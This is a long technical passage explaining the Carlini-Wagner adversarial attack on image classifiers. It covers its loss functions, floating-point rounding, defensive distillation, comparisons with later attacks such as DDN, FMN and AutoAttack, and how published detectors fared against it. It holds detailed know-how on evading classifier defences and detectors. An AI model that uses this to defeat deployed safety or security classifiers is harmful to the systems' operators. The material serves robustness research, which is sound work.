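This explanation fits f₄ well, but it doesn't fit f₁ if f₁ is ordinary cross-entropy for the target class, because that loss is steepest at the start, as the table shows. The measured gradients and the minus sign in the printed formula would both fit cross-entropy for the correct label. However, pushing an image away from its correct label does not steer it towards a chosen target, so that version could hardly have succeeded 100% of the time with the hardest target. It remains unclear why f₁ performed worse.

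Later work supports a more favourable view of targeted cross-entropy. In *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks*, Ozbulak, Gasparyan and colleagues (2020) derived the gradient of this loss for three stages of an attack. While the network is confident in another class, the gradient is approximately that class's logit gradient minus the target's, which is also the gradient of the logit margin. The gradient shrinks when no class has a clear lead, and approaches zero only when the network is confident in the target.

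Ozbulak and colleagues also tested the losses on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, changing the image by the same amount at each step for every loss. Cross-entropy changed the prediction to the target after 55 steps on average, against 95 for a loss modelled on Carlini and Wagner's, and it needed the least total L2 change. The comparison is not quite fair to the Opt attack, because they set κ to 20 instead of the usual 0 and adjusted the weights of the two logits to maintain that margin.

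### Logits as ratios of probabilities

The strong result for f₅ has a simple mathematical basis. Dividing one softmax probability by another cancels the sum in the denominator, which leaves

Fᵢ / Fₜ = exp(Zᵢ − Zₜ), and so Zᵢ − Zₜ = log(Fᵢ / Fₜ)

The logit margin is the logarithm of a ratio between two probabilities, so anyone with the exact probabilities could calculate it without seeing the logits. The only information softmax discards is any constant added to all the logits, which doesn't affect the margin. Using logits therefore gives the attack a better scale and better numerical precision, but no extra information.

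Take three classes with logits of 12, 10 and 3, and let the second be the target. The softmax probabilities are 88.1%, 11.9% and 0.01%. The natural logarithm of 88.1/11.9 is 2, which is also the difference between the first two logits, 12 − 10.

Multiplying all three logits by 100 gives 1,200, 1,000 and 300 and leaves the label unchanged. The target's exact probability becomes about 10⁻⁸⁷, but 32-bit numbers, the usual format for neural networks, cannot represent a positive value below about 10⁻⁴⁵. The computer therefore stores the target's probability as 0 and the first class's as 1. The ratio of the two probabilities is then unusable, but subtracting the logits still gives 200.

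The logit difference at which this happens depends on the number format. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) puts it at about 17 for 16-bit numbers, 103 for 32-bit and 744 for 64-bit. Switching to 64-bit numbers would fix the example above, but not if its logits were another ten times larger.

Rounding starts earlier for probabilities near 1 than for those near 0. In 32-bit arithmetic, the winning class gets a probability of exactly 1 once it leads by about 17 logits, so leads of 20 and 40 look identical after softmax. This is a second reason to use logits, because the confidence parameter κ would otherwise have no effect beyond that point. In *How the Softmax Output is Misleading for Evaluating the Strength*, Ozbulak, De Neve and Van Messem (2018) altered a photograph of an arctic fox so that a network labelled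 it a radio. Three versions all had a confidence of 1, although their highest logits were roughly 100, 500 and 4,000. No image in the ImageNet validation set produced a logit above about 52.

Whether an attack survives this rounding depends on which loss it uses. For the logits of 1,200, 1,000 and 300:

| Loss | Gradient in exact arithmetic | Result after rounding |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the target, Fₜ | Fₜ·(∇Zₜ − Σⱼ Fⱼ∇Zⱼ) | 0, because Fₜ is 0 |
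| Cross-entropy for the correct label y (untargeted) | Σⱼ Fⱼ∇Zⱼ − ∇Zᵧ | 0, because Fᵧ is 1 and the rest are 0 |
| Cross-entropy for the target t (targeted) | Σⱼ Fⱼ∇Zⱼ − ∇Zₜ | ∇Z₁ − ∇Z₂ |
| Logit margin | ∇Z₁ − ∇Z₂ | ∇Z₁ − ∇Z₂ |

Targeted cross-entropy keeps its gradient only if the program computes it from the logits, as log Σⱼ exp(Zⱼ) − Zₜ. Subtracting the largest logit before taking exponentials keeps the sum within range, and the loss comes out as 200. On the same network, a program that first computes the probability and then takes its logarithm gets the logarithm of zero and loses the gradient.

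The same formula shows why f₅ comes so close to f₆. With ten classes, as long as another class leads, the negative log of the target's probability is at least the logit margin and at most log 10 (about 2.3) above it. In the unscaled example, the two values are 2.13 and 2. They differ mainly near the boundary, where the slope of the negative log drops to about one half but the slope of the margin does not drop.

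### Defensive distillation

Defensive distillation, the defence that Carlini and Wagner set out to break, produces almost exactly this kind of rescaling. The defender first trains a network with a modified softmax that divides every logit by a constant T, the temperature. That network's probabilities then become soft labels for the training images, so an image of a 7 might be labelled 80% seven and 20% one. The defender trains a second network of the same shape on these labels, again dividing by T, and sets T back to 1 when the second network is put into use.

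During training, the second network has to compensate for the division, so it learns logits that are about T times larger than normal. Once the division stops, softmax receives these large logits and gives the winning class a probability of practically 1, and in most cases the others round to 0. Carlini and Wagner added up the absolute values of each image's logits and got an average of 5.8 (standard deviation 6.4) for an ordinary network and 482 (standard deviation 457) for one distilled at T = 100.

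Attacks that depend on those probabilities get a gradient of zero almost everywhere. This stopped the L-BFGS attack of Szegedy and colleagues as well as DeepFool, an untargeted attack that approximates the network as linear around the current image. Carlini and Wagner showed that L-BFGS works again if it minimises the logit margin. It also works with its original loss if the attacker divides the logits by T before applying softmax. Neither change alters the network, so the adversarial examples must have existed even when the original attacks failed to find them.

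The fast gradient sign method also failed at first because its gradients were nearly all zero, but dividing the logits by T did not restore its effectiveness, and Carlini and Wagner say they cannot explain why. Vanishing gradients therefore account for most of distillation's effect on earlier attacks, though perhaps not all of it.

Carlini and Wagner's own attacks always succeeded, though the adversarial examples were somewhat further from the originals than on undefended networks. With random targets, the mean L2 distortion rose by a quarter on MNIST and nearly doubled on CIFAR-10, from 0.33 to 0.60. Even 0.60 is a tiny change. Spread evenly over all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, it changes each value by less than three of the 255 brightness levels.

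Carlini and Wagner also varied the temperature and found that raising it made one kind of attack fail without moving adversarial examples further away. The designers of distillation had reported that the success rate of attacks on MNIST fell from 91% at T = 1 to 24% at T = 5 and 0.5% at T = 100, which seemed to show that a higher temperature made the network safer. Carlini and Wagner saw the same decline when they repeated the experiment with JSMA, which changes a few pixels by a large amount. With their L2 attack, however, the correlation between temperature and mean distance to an adversarial example was −0.05.

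JSMA originally used logits. A later version, used to test distillation, takes probabilities instead and fails because of rounding. The logit version also fails, but because it ranks pixels using the sum of all the other classes' logits, so an unlikely class counts as much as a likely one. If a change would raise the target's logit by 10 but the least likely class's logit by 15, JSMA may reject it, even if the unlikely class only rises from −100 to −85 and still has no chance of being predicted. The logit margin avoids this problem because it depends only on the target's logit and the highest logit among the other classes.

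Carlini and Wagner suggest that distillation makes this flaw worse by magnifying the logits, but magnification alone cannot be the cause. If every logit were T times larger, every effect that JSMA ranks would also be T times larger, and JSMA would choose the same pixels. For the explanation to work, distillation must also change how the logits vary relative to one another, for instance by making those of the unlikely classes more erratic.

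### Later work on losses and rounding

The same failure also occurs in defences unrelated to distillation. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) ran PGD on a CIFAR-10 network from a 2019 defence. With untargeted cross-entropy as the loss, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and the attack was largely ineffective. Dividing the logits by a constant was enough to make it work.

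Yu and colleagues report that a network with the same defence classified 81% of images correctly without an attack. Under 100 steps of PGD, it still classified 79% correctly when the loss was cross-entropy, but only 40% when the loss was the logit margin. A researcher who used only cross-entropy would have concluded that the defence worked almost perfectly.

Such large gaps are rare. Across 43 networks trained to resist L∞ attacks, Croce and Hein found that the best standard version of PGD left an average of 54.8% of images correctly classified when it used cross-entropy and 50.4% when it used the logit margin. For networks trained to resist L2 attacks, which are closer to the Opt attack's usual setting, they describe the differences between losses as marginal. Among the five such networks that Yu and colleagues tested, the logit margin was stronger on three and cross-entropy on two, always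 by less than one percentage point.

The logit margin scales with the logits, so, as Croce and Hein point out, an extreme rescaling could in principle disrupt its gradients too. The Opt attack's search for c compensates for ordinary differences in scale, but PGD has no such constant. Croce and Hein therefore proposed the difference of logits ratio (DLR), which divides the correct class's lead by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits and negates the result. For logits of 12, 10 and 3, with the first class correct, the loss is −2/9, and multiplying all three logits by 100 does not change it. On average, standard PGD did about equally well with DLR and the logit margin, but it had fewer severe failures with DLR.

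Attacks can also handle scale by keeping cross-entropy and rescaling the logits before computing it. Yu and colleagues build on an earlier loss called MIFPE, which divides all the logits by the gap between the highest and second highest. Both versions of the example then become 6, 5 and 1.5, and softmax gives usable probabilities again. Their variant recalculates the best scale at every step. On one strong CIFAR-10 defence, the model still classified 68.0% of images correctly under PGD with plain cross-entropy, 66.7% with the logit margin and 65.95% with the new loss. Much of the apparent weakness of cross-entropy therefore came from the scale of the logits, which is consistent with the log-ratio identity. Their experiments covered only untargeted attacks.

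*Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) challenges the case for logits more directly. Its loss is the highest wrong-class probability minus the correct class's probability, which is essentially an untargeted version of f₂, the objective that failed so often in Carlini and Wagner's comparison. This loss beat cross-entropy, DLR and the logit margin on each of 29 networks trained on adversarial examples. The advantage over the best of the three ranged from 0.03 to 1.56 percentage points and averaged 1.22 points on ImageNet.

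The two results are compatible because the attacks work differently. Xie and colleagues used PGD, which takes the sign of the gradient at each step, so a gradient of one millionth moves the image as far as a gradient of one half. PGD also has no distance term, so there is no c to choose. A small gradient is a problem for PGD only if it rounds to zero, which is less likely in networks trained on adversarial examples because they tend to be less confident than ordinary ones. Carlini and Wagner's argument against probabilities therefore applies to attacks that add a distance penalty with a fixed weight, as Opt does, but not to every attack.

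Xie and colleagues attribute the improvement to probabilities depending on all the logits. The logit margin considers only two classes at a time, and its gradient weights them equally. *Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) shows that if the correct class's logit changes much faster than its rival's, and the two gradients point in opposite directions, the first can dominate. In the paper's one-dimensional example, the attack follows the stronger gradient to a point where the classifier is still right, although an adversarial example lies in the other direction. The paper proposes splitting the margin and exploiting its two parts separately.

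The advantage of logits is clearer for attacks that need a large margin in favour of the target, such as those meant to fool a second network. *Logit Margin Matters* (2023) reports that with cross-entropy, this margin rises quickly and then levels off, as expected when the gradient vanishes for a confident target. With the logit-margin loss, it does not level off like this, because the slope of the loss stays constant until the margin reaches κ.

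All of these losses are designed for networks that give each class one score and choose the class with the highest score. In *Effects of Loss Functions And Target Representations on Adversarial Robustness*, Saito and Roy (2018) instead gave each class a random code of 128 numbers and chose the class whose code was closest to the network's output. The unmodified Carlini-Wagner attack left at least 97.5% of MNIST images correctly classified on these networks, compared with 0.8% on a conventional network. Part of that difference may arise because the attack compares the wrong numbers. They therefore wrote a version that replaces the logits with distances to the class codes, and report that their network still resisted it better than a conventional one.

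## How strong the attack is compared with others

Carlini and Wagner recommended their attack as a baseline because, in their tests, it found closer adversarial examples than earlier attacks. That comparison dates from 2016, and newer attacks now find examples at least as close with a small fraction of the computation. On ordinary undefended networks, though, a good implementation of Opt still comes within a few percent of the best results.

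### The original comparison

Carlini and Wagner tested the attacks on the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and of CIFAR-10, and on 1,000 ImageNet photographs that the Inception v3 network classified correctly. They compared their L2 attack with DeepFool, which repeatedly steps towards the nearest boundary in its linear approximation of the network. DeepFool is untargeted, so they used their own attack's results for the easiest wrong class.

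| Dataset | Opt, mean L2 | DeepFool, mean L2 |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.36 | 2.11 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.32 | 0.91 |

Both attacks succeeded on every image. The comparison favours Opt a little, because Opt attacked many wrong classes in turn and kept the result closest to the original image, while DeepFool ran once. The MNIST figure is well below the 1.94 from the comparison of objectives. That comparison used different images, and the paper does not explain the difference between the two figures.

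In the L0 comparison on MNIST, JSMA changed at least 45 pixels on average to reach a random target, while Opt changed 16. On ImageNet, Opt always succeeded. Carlini and Wagner counted JSMA as failing every time there, because each step would have required checking about 2³⁶ pairs of values.

The L∞ results were much closer. FGSM reached a random target on only 42% of MNIST images, but its iterative version (BIM, run here with a search for the smallest limit that works) never failed on MNIST or CIFAR-10. For the easiest target on CIFAR-10, BIM did slightly better than Opt: its largest change averaged 0.0078, compared with 0.0092 for Opt. So the paper's statement that its attacks found closer examples for every distance and dataset is not quite right.

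Opt typically took 10 to 100 times as long as earlier L2 and L∞ attacks, and about 10 times as long as BIM. Carlini and Wagner gave no exact timings because only some of the programs could process many images at once.

Opt's large lead over DeepFool shrank when Rony reran both attacks on the same network designs and got mean distances of 0.154 for Opt and 0.180 for DeepFool on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, DeepFool's mean distance was smaller than Opt's, at 0.38 against 0.47, but it failed on 1.5% of the images. Carlini and Wagner wrote their own version of DeepFool, while Rony used one from a library, which may explain part of the difference between their results. Opt was clearly better on MNIST, where DeepFool failed on a quarter of the images, and on networks trained to resist attacks.

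### Faster searches for the closest example

Much of Opt's computation goes into searching for c. In Rony's MNIST runs, the best c ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵ across images, a factor of about 65,000, so a value that works well for one image may be useless for another.

Rony's own attack, DDN (decoupled direction and norm), has no c. It keeps a length ε for the change to the image, which it cuts by 5% if the current image fools the classifier and raises by 5% if not. It then takes a step along the gradient of the cross-entropy loss and rescales the total change to length ε. DDN uses only the gradient's direction, so the enormous variation in the gradient's size during the search doesn't affect it. In the two-pixel example, the gradient always points straight at the boundary, so ε falls from about 1 to 0.141 in about 40 steps, then moves up and down around that value.

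The table compares Opt with DDN. Opt ran at full length, with nine values of c and up to 10,000 iterations for each, while DDN ran for 1,000 steps. Both attacks were untargeted and succeeded on all 1,000 images in each dataset.

| Dataset | Attack | Mean L2 | Gradient computations | Time for 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Opt | 1.396 | 54,007 | 14 minutes |
| MNIST | DDN | 1.424 | 1,000 | 15 seconds |
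| CIFAR-10 | Opt | 0.154 | 36,009 | 30 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 | DDN | 0.148 | 1,000 | 48 seconds |
| ImageNet | Opt | 0.469 | 21,309 | 35 hours |
| ImageNet | DDN | 0.362 | 1,000 | 1.6 hours |

Opt is still slightly better than DDN on MNIST, but it needs many iterations. When Rony allowed it only 100 iterations with a fixed c, it reached the hardest wrong class on 32% of images, while DDN reached it on all of them with 100 steps.

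DDN's lead on ImageNet is less certain than it looks in the table. Rony's version of Opt averaged 0.469, but Carlini and Wagner had reported 0.32 for the same type of network, which is better than DDN's 0.362. Carlini and Wagner may have got the lower figure by trying many target classes. For targeted attacks, Rony compared DDN with Carlini and Wagner's published figures, and DDN's distances were smaller, at 0.84 against 0.96 for random targets and 1.22 against 2.22 for the hardest.

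Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, extended the idea to other distances. Their attack, FMN, also adjusts a length ε, but it uses the logit margin as its loss, as Opt does. Until it finds an adversarial image, FMN estimates the remaining distance to the boundary by dividing the margin by the size of the margin's gradient. In the two-pixel example, the margin is 1 and the gradient's size is 7.07, so the estimate is 0.141, which is exact because the example network is linear. On a real network, the estimate is approximate, and FMN corrects it as it runs.

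Pintor and colleagues gave each attack 1,000 queries (forward passes through the network) and tuned its settings separately for each image. On an undefended MNIST network, the median L2 distortion was 1.49 for Opt, 1.46 for DDN and 1.41 for FMN. On each of three CIFAR-10 networks trained to resist attacks, the three medians differed by at most 0.06.

The exception was an MNIST network trained to resist L∞ attacks, where the medians were 4.22 for Opt, 1.71 for DDN and 1.23 for FMN. Testing that network with Opt alone, at this budget, would have made it look more than three times as robust as it was. Opt needed 799 queries to get within 10% of its final value on this network, compared with 94 for FMN. Each query took about 4 milliseconds with either attack, so Opt was slower because it needed more queries.

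### Attacks with a fixed limit

DDN and FMN, like Opt, search for the closest adversarial image. Fixed-budget attacks search only for an adversarial image within a given distance ε. Their usual result is robust accuracy, the share of images that the network still classifies correctly under attack, so they don't produce a distortion figure to compare with Opt's.

The best-known suite of this kind is AutoAttack, from Croce and Hein. It combines four attacks:

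- APGD with cross-entropy, a form of PGD that halves its step size when progress stalls
- APGD with a targeted version of the DLR loss, run against nine wrong classes
- FAB, which looks for the nearest point on the boundary
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients and makes up to 5,000 queries

AutoAttack is a suite of attacks with nothing for the user to tune. Croce and Hein ran it on more than 50 networks from 35 papers and nearly always got a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported. For 13 networks, the difference was more than 10 percentage points. They proposed AutoAttack as the minimal test for any new defence, the role Carlini and Wagner had wanted for their own attack.

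*Sequential Difference Maximization* (2025) compared its new attack with C&W and others, giving each 1,000 steps against defended networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The error rate under the new attack was 3.77 points higher than under C&W, 3.49 higher than under PGD, and 2.80 and 1.57 higher than under two versions of APGD, so C&W was the weakest of these attacks, just behind PGD. But every attack in the test had the same distance limit and a fixed step size, while Opt in its standard form has no distance limit. "C&W" here probably means a PGD-style search with the logit margin as its loss, so the result is weak evidence about Opt itself.

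### Rankings under equal conditions

The most thorough comparison that includes Opt is *AttackBench*, which allows each attack 2,000 passes through the network, counting forward and backward passes separately. For each image, it records the smallest distance that any attack found. It scores each attack by how closely its own distances match these across all images, with 100% for a perfect match. For attacks that work within a fixed distance limit, it searches for the smallest limit at which each one succeeds.

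Across five CIFAR-10 networks, DDN and APGD tied for first place in L2 with 92.9%, and FMN came fifth with 90.8%. Opt did not make the top five. Its best implementation averaged about 82%, but scores varied widely between networks and between software libraries.

| Network | Best attack | DDN | Opt, worst to best library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 98.9% | 98.0% | 65.3% to 96.0% |
| Adversarial training with augmented data | 98.4% | 96.6% | 68.8% to 95.5% |
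| Adversarial training meant to generalise to unseen attacks | 98.0% | 98.0% | 44.8% to 95.2% |
| Defence that obscures gradients | 95.8% | 83.2% | 58.0% to 79.0% |
| Certified defence | 88.7% | 88.7% | 44.0% to 60.3% |

On the first three networks, the best version of Opt is within about three points of the best attack, but it is far behind on the last two. In the first row, which is the relevant one for a detector that guards an ordinary classifier, the choice of library matters much more than the choice between Opt and DDN.

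Torchattacks scores lowest on the undefended network because it leaves c to the user instead of searching for it. The version in Adversarial Robustness Toolbox also scores lower, because it computes the gradients of the two logits separately. This takes two backward passes per step instead of one, so it completes fewer steps before reaching the cap.

The cap generally puts Opt at a disadvantage, because *AttackBench* had to shorten the attack's default search to fit within 2,000 passes. Its ranking therefore reflects the shortened search, and a full run may do better, as Rony's MNIST results suggest.

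The L∞ attack named after Carlini and Wagner was among the five worst on CIFAR-10, scoring 62.5%, compared with 97.6% for the best attack. One of the two implementations behind that result comes from Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, whose L∞ attack is not the original algorithm, so the score is weak evidence of how well the version in the 2016 paper performs.

By 2026, the focus had moved from single attacks to combinations. *Adversarial Frontiers* builds ensembles of minimum-distance attacks by repeatedly giving more queries to whichever attack improves the overall result most per query. It tested the ensembles on 13 defences not used to build them. In L2, the ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of the 13 with 4,000 queries per image, while AutoAttack used up to 7,566. In L∞, the ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack on at most 10.

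The same paper found that changing ε in the L2 tests moved 17 CIFAR-10 defences by at least five places in AutoAttack's ranking. This is a good reason to measure distances, because a minimum-distance attack such as Opt doesn't require choosing one ε. A single run on each image is enough to estimate accuracy at every ε.

### What a short distance can show

Opt and its successors give only an upper bound on the smallest distance, and Rony's results show that this bound can be loose. On an MNIST network trained to resist attacks, the mean distance was 2.08 for Opt and 1.84 for DDN. Taking the closest result from Opt, DDN and DeepFool for each image lowered the mean to 1.69, so DDN, the best attack on average, had missed closer examples that another attack found. The scores in *AttackBench* have the same limitation. An attack that scored 100% would have matched the best of the attacks in the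 pool, but all of them could have missed closer examples.

A short distance also doesn't mean that an adversarial image is hard to detect. None of these comparisons included a detector, and the two kinds of attack produce different images. In the two-pixel example, an attack that maximises class B's lead within an L2 limit of 0.424 ends at (0.4, 0.8), where the network gives that class a probability of 88%. Opt with κ = 0 stops near (0.6, 0.6), at a third of the distance, with the two classes almost tied. A detector that responds to the size of the change would catch the first image more easily, but one that looks for near-ties between classes would catch the Opt image, even though it is closer to the original.

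## Detectors tested against the unmodified attack

Some of the first papers on detection tested their detectors with FGSM and JSMA, which Carlini and Wagner considered too weak for this purpose. They point out that FGSM's inventors wanted to show how linear neural networks are, not to produce high-quality adversarial examples. In 2017, they therefore tested ten published detectors against their own L2 attack. In the first round they did not try to evade the detectors, yet six of the ten proved much less effective than their designers had believed.

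### Why detection papers use the attack

The Opt attack is useful mainly because it exposes detectors that recognise only crude changes. FGSM with a limit of 8/255, a common setting, shifts all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by the same amount, giving an L2 distance of about 1.7. The Opt images that Carlini and Wagner made for an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier had an average L2 distance of 0.17 from their originals. A detector that responds to the size or regularity of the change could therefore catch every FGSM image and still miss most Opt images.

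The attack is also convenient. Carlini's code is public, and several attack libraries include a version of it. The confidence parameter κ lets a tester make the classifier more or less certain of an image's label, which matters for detectors that look for doubtful labels. For an adaptive test, the tester can keep the same program and replace the logits with a function that includes the detector's output. In 2016 Carlini and Wagner proposed the attack as a baseline for defences in general, and in 2017 they called their way of testing detectors a "useful baseline" that designers should follow as a first step.

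The attack remains close to the best on the undefended classifiers that many detectors guard, though it is no longer the fastest or strongest choice. A detector that misses the images it produces has a weakness, even if testers could have found it sooner with a faster attack.

### What an oblivious test can decide

Carlini and Wagner first test a detector against the unmodified attack, which they expect any detector to catch easily. A detector that fails this test will fail the harder ones too. If the detector passes, they attack again with a new loss function that penalises detection. They test an attacker with partial knowledge only when the detector catches the unmodified attack but fails against the adapted one, because in every other case the result follows from the earlier tests.

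A failure is decisive only for the version of the detector that was tested. Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild seven of the ten detectors because the designers had not released their code, even after the two contacted them. Better copies of those detectors might have scored higher. The false positive rate also matters, since almost any detector can catch most attacks if it flags enough natural images.

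Passing an oblivious test shows that the attack's images differ from natural ones in the property the detector measures. It doesn't show whether every adversarial image must differ in this way or whether the difference is a side effect of one attack on one dataset.

### Ten detectors in 2017

The ten detectors came from the first seven papers published on the subject. Carlini and Wagner tested them with an MNIST classifier that was 99.4% accurate and a CIFAR-10 classifier that was 91.5% accurate. They reported how well nine of the detectors performed against the unmodified attack. The tenth, by Bhagoji and colleagues, reduces each image to a few components before classifying it. Carlini and Wagner only attacked this detector directly.

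| Designers | Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues | Classifier retrained with an extra "adversarial" class | Caught 98.5% | Caught 70% at 40% false positives |
| Gong and colleagues | Separate network that examines the image | Caught 98% | Caught 70% at 40% false positives |
| Metzen and colleagues | Separate network that examines a hidden layer | No result | Caught 81% at 28% false positives |
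| Hendrycks and Gimpel | Principal components of the pixels | Detected the attack | No detectable difference |
| Li and Li | Principal components of hidden layers, first stage | Caught 62% at 37% false positives | Caught 56% at 40% false positives |
| Grosse and colleagues | Statistical test on sets of images | No difference found | No difference found |
| Feinman and colleagues | Kernel density in the last hidden layer | Detected the attack | Rated 80% of adversarial images as more likely than their originals |
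| Feinman and colleagues | Uncertainty under random dropout | Caught 75% | Caught 95% |
| Li and Li | Blurring the image before classification | 80% of images lost their wrong label | No result |

The two detectors at the top of the table caught nearly all FGSM and JSMA images. After Carlini and Wagner trained them on Opt images, they also did well against Opt on MNIST, and they caught targeted attacks even when trained only on untargeted ones. They did much worse on CIFAR-10, where catching 70% of the adversarial images meant also flagging 40% of the natural ones. Neither team had claimed that its detector worked on CIFAR-10, so this result shows a limit of the method but doesn't contradict their reported results.

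The result for Metzen's detector is the clearest evidence that testing against weak attacks can mislead, because only the attack changed. On CIFAR-10, the detector recognised 99% of FGSM and JSMA images but only 81% of Opt images, with false alarms on 28% of natural images. If 10 inputs in 1,000 were adversarial, it would catch about eight of them and also flag about 277 natural images. Carlini and Wagner say that the detector was very hard to train and that 81% was the best they could achieve after trying different optimisers and settings, so some of the drop may come from the training.

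Li and Li's detector shows a larger drop, but the comparison is less direct. They reported that its first stage caught 80% of adversarial images with no false positives, using ImageNet photographs and the older L-BFGS attack. Against Opt on MNIST, the first stage caught 62% with a 37% false positive rate. Both the dataset and the attack changed, so the drop can't be attributed to Opt alone. Even so, flagging 37% of all images at random would catch 37% of the adversarial ones, so the first stage was only 25 percentage points better than chance.

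The full detector was even worse because it is a cascade that accepts an image as natural only if every stage does, so false positives accumulate. Six independent stages, each with a false positive rate of 37%, would together reject about 94% of natural images. Carlini and Wagner measured the whole cascade's false positive rate at 92% on MNIST and 98% on CIFAR-10.

Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector worked on MNIST, but Carlini and Wagner traced its success to the black border around the digits, which has little to do with adversarial examples. The detector uses principal component analysis, which describes each image as a sum of patterns, ordered by how much they vary across the training images. Adversarial images had unusually large values for the last patterns. Border pixels are almost always exactly zero in unmodified images, so the last 74 of the 784 patterns consist mostly of border pixels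 and account for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variation in the training data. The attack can change any pixel, and even a slight change to the border produces unusually large values for these patterns. The difference disappears on CIFAR-10, whose photographs have no such border.

### Statistical tests, density and randomness

Grosse's statistical test has an easier task than an ordinary detector because it classifies a whole set of images, which are either all natural or all adversarial. It computes the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of how much two sets differ, between this set and a set of natural images. It then mixes the two sets, splits them at random many times, and checks how often a random split gives an MMD at least as large. If that happens often, there is no evidence that the sets differ.

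The MMD test found no significant difference with 100 Opt images from MNIST or with 10,000 images from CIFAR-10, the entire test set. Carlini and Wagner conclude that statistical tests will not detect adversarial examples without significant modification, because MMD is among the most powerful tests of its kind. That is a broad conclusion to draw from one test, especially since they used a fast approximation. *FeatureLens* later used an MMD score, but it computes the score from image statistics and combines it with 50 other features.

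The kernel density detector of Feinman and colleagues scores an image by how close it is, in the last hidden layer, to the training images of its predicted class, and flags images with low scores. On CIFAR-10, the adversarial image closest to the original scored higher than the original 80% of the time, so the detector would tend to miss adversarial images and flag natural ones.

The 80% figure doesn't establish that reversing the rule, so that high scores count as suspicious, would give a working detector. It comes from comparing each adversarial image with its own original, but a detector receives one image without the original and has to use the same threshold for every image. If natural images differ widely in density, a small rise in most of them would not be detectable with a single threshold.

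The dropout detector of Feinman and colleagues was the only one in the survey that did better on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units in the network. The detector classifies each image many times with different units switched off (30 times in the survey), adds up the variances of the class probabilities, and flags the image if the total exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.02, it caught 96% of FGSM and JSMA images on MNIST with a false positive rate below 1%. It caught 75% of Opt images on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10.

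The attack tends to stop near a tie between two classes, which probably helps this detector. Switching off a few units can easily change the label of such an image, while a typical natural image keeps its label. The same tendency would explain why a simple blur works so well. Li and Li averaged each pixel with its neighbours in a 3-by-3 square before classification, which removed the wrong label from 80% of the MNIST images. If this explanation is right, both methods depend on the attacker choosing a low κ.

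### The survey's recommendations

Carlini and Wagner end with advice that they admit may seem obvious, though most of the papers they examined had followed none of it:

- Test with the strongest known attacks, and use FGSM and JSMA only as a first check.
- Show that an attacker who knows about the detector also fails.
- Report true and false positive rates, including at least the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate.
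- Use more datasets than MNIST.
- Release the code.

Carlini and Wagner's advice on datasets comes directly from their results. On CIFAR-10, methods whose designers had tested them only on MNIST could not produce an accurate classifier, failed to detect even FGSM, or were weaker than the other methods. Carlini and Wagner considered CIFAR-10 a reasonable test at the time and expected that better defences would eventually need harder datasets such as ImageNet.

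The survey's results for oblivious attacks do not follow its own advice on false positives. It reports figures at false positive rates of 28%, 37% and 40%, and gives no false positive rate for dropout against Opt. The figures can show that a detector fails, but they cannot be used to rank the detectors.

### Recent detector papers

Five papers from 2025 and 2026 illustrate current practice, though they are too few to represent the whole field. *FeatureLens* computes statistics of an image, mostly about changes in brightness, and passes them to a small classifier. *AdvScan* measures the power a microcontroller uses while running the classifier and compares it with the usual pattern for the predicted class. *Provable Adversarial Detection* compares an image's neighbours in a hidden layer with its neighbours after rounding each pixel value up or down to a nearby prime number, according to a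 secret key.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far train a second network, the verifier, and flag an image if the verifier gives the classifier's label a low probability. *VoteAlign* (Wan and Yang, 2026) combines scores from several layers of CLIP, a model that recognises photographs by comparing them with written class names. The paper mentions the Carlini-Wagner attack but does not test it.

| Paper | Attacks tested | Settings given for Carlini-Wagner | Result against it | Adaptive test |
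|---|---|---|---|---|
| *FeatureLens* | C&W, FGSM, PGD, DAmageNet | None in the main text | 99.70% accuracy, 99.98% AUC | None in the main text |
| *AdvScan* | C&W, FGSM, PGD | L0, L2 and L∞; c from 0.1 to 1.0 | 99.987% accuracy over all attacks together | Limited |
| *Provable Adversarial Detection* | C&W and 12 others in the main comparison | κ = 0 | 97.0% accuracy | Yes |
| Vashagh and Razavi-Far | C&W-style, PGD, APGD, refined AutoAttack | L2 limit of 3.0; 160 iterations; learning rate 0.01 | 64.5% AUC on CIFAR-10, in an adaptive test | Yes, for every attack |
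| Wan and Yang | PGD, APGD, AutoAttack | Attack absent | No result | No |

(DAmageNet is a ready-made collection of adversarial photographs.)

### Missing and unusual settings

None of the four papers that use the attack describes its settings in enough detail for a reader to repeat the run. *Provable Adversarial Detection* has a table of settings for 13 of its 16 attacks, but the Carlini-Wagner entry gives only κ = 0. It omits the number of iterations and the search range for c, and the formula does not specify the norm. The same table gives the distance limits for PGD and similar attacks. *FeatureLens* describes Carlini-Wagner as a norm-bounded attack like FGSM and PGD. The standard Opt attack has no such bound, so either the description is imprecise or the experiments used a different version.

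*AdvScan* gives more detail, but its version of the attack is unusual. It tries ten fixed values of c, from 0.1 to 1.0, whereas Carlini's code searches for the smallest value that works on each image. Its formula also uses F, Carlini and Wagner's symbol for probabilities. If F means probabilities here too, the objective is f₂, which often failed in their comparison of objectives. If it means logits, the objective is the standard one with κ = 0.

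In one experiment, *AdvScan* describes successful attacks that turn a 0 into a 6 as strongly activating the output for 6 and suppressing the output for 0. Opt with κ = 0 normally stops when the two outputs are nearly equal. The description covers FGSM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner together, so it may mainly reflect the first two. If it also fits the Carlini-Wagner images, they went further past the decision boundary than necessary, which could make them easier to detect.

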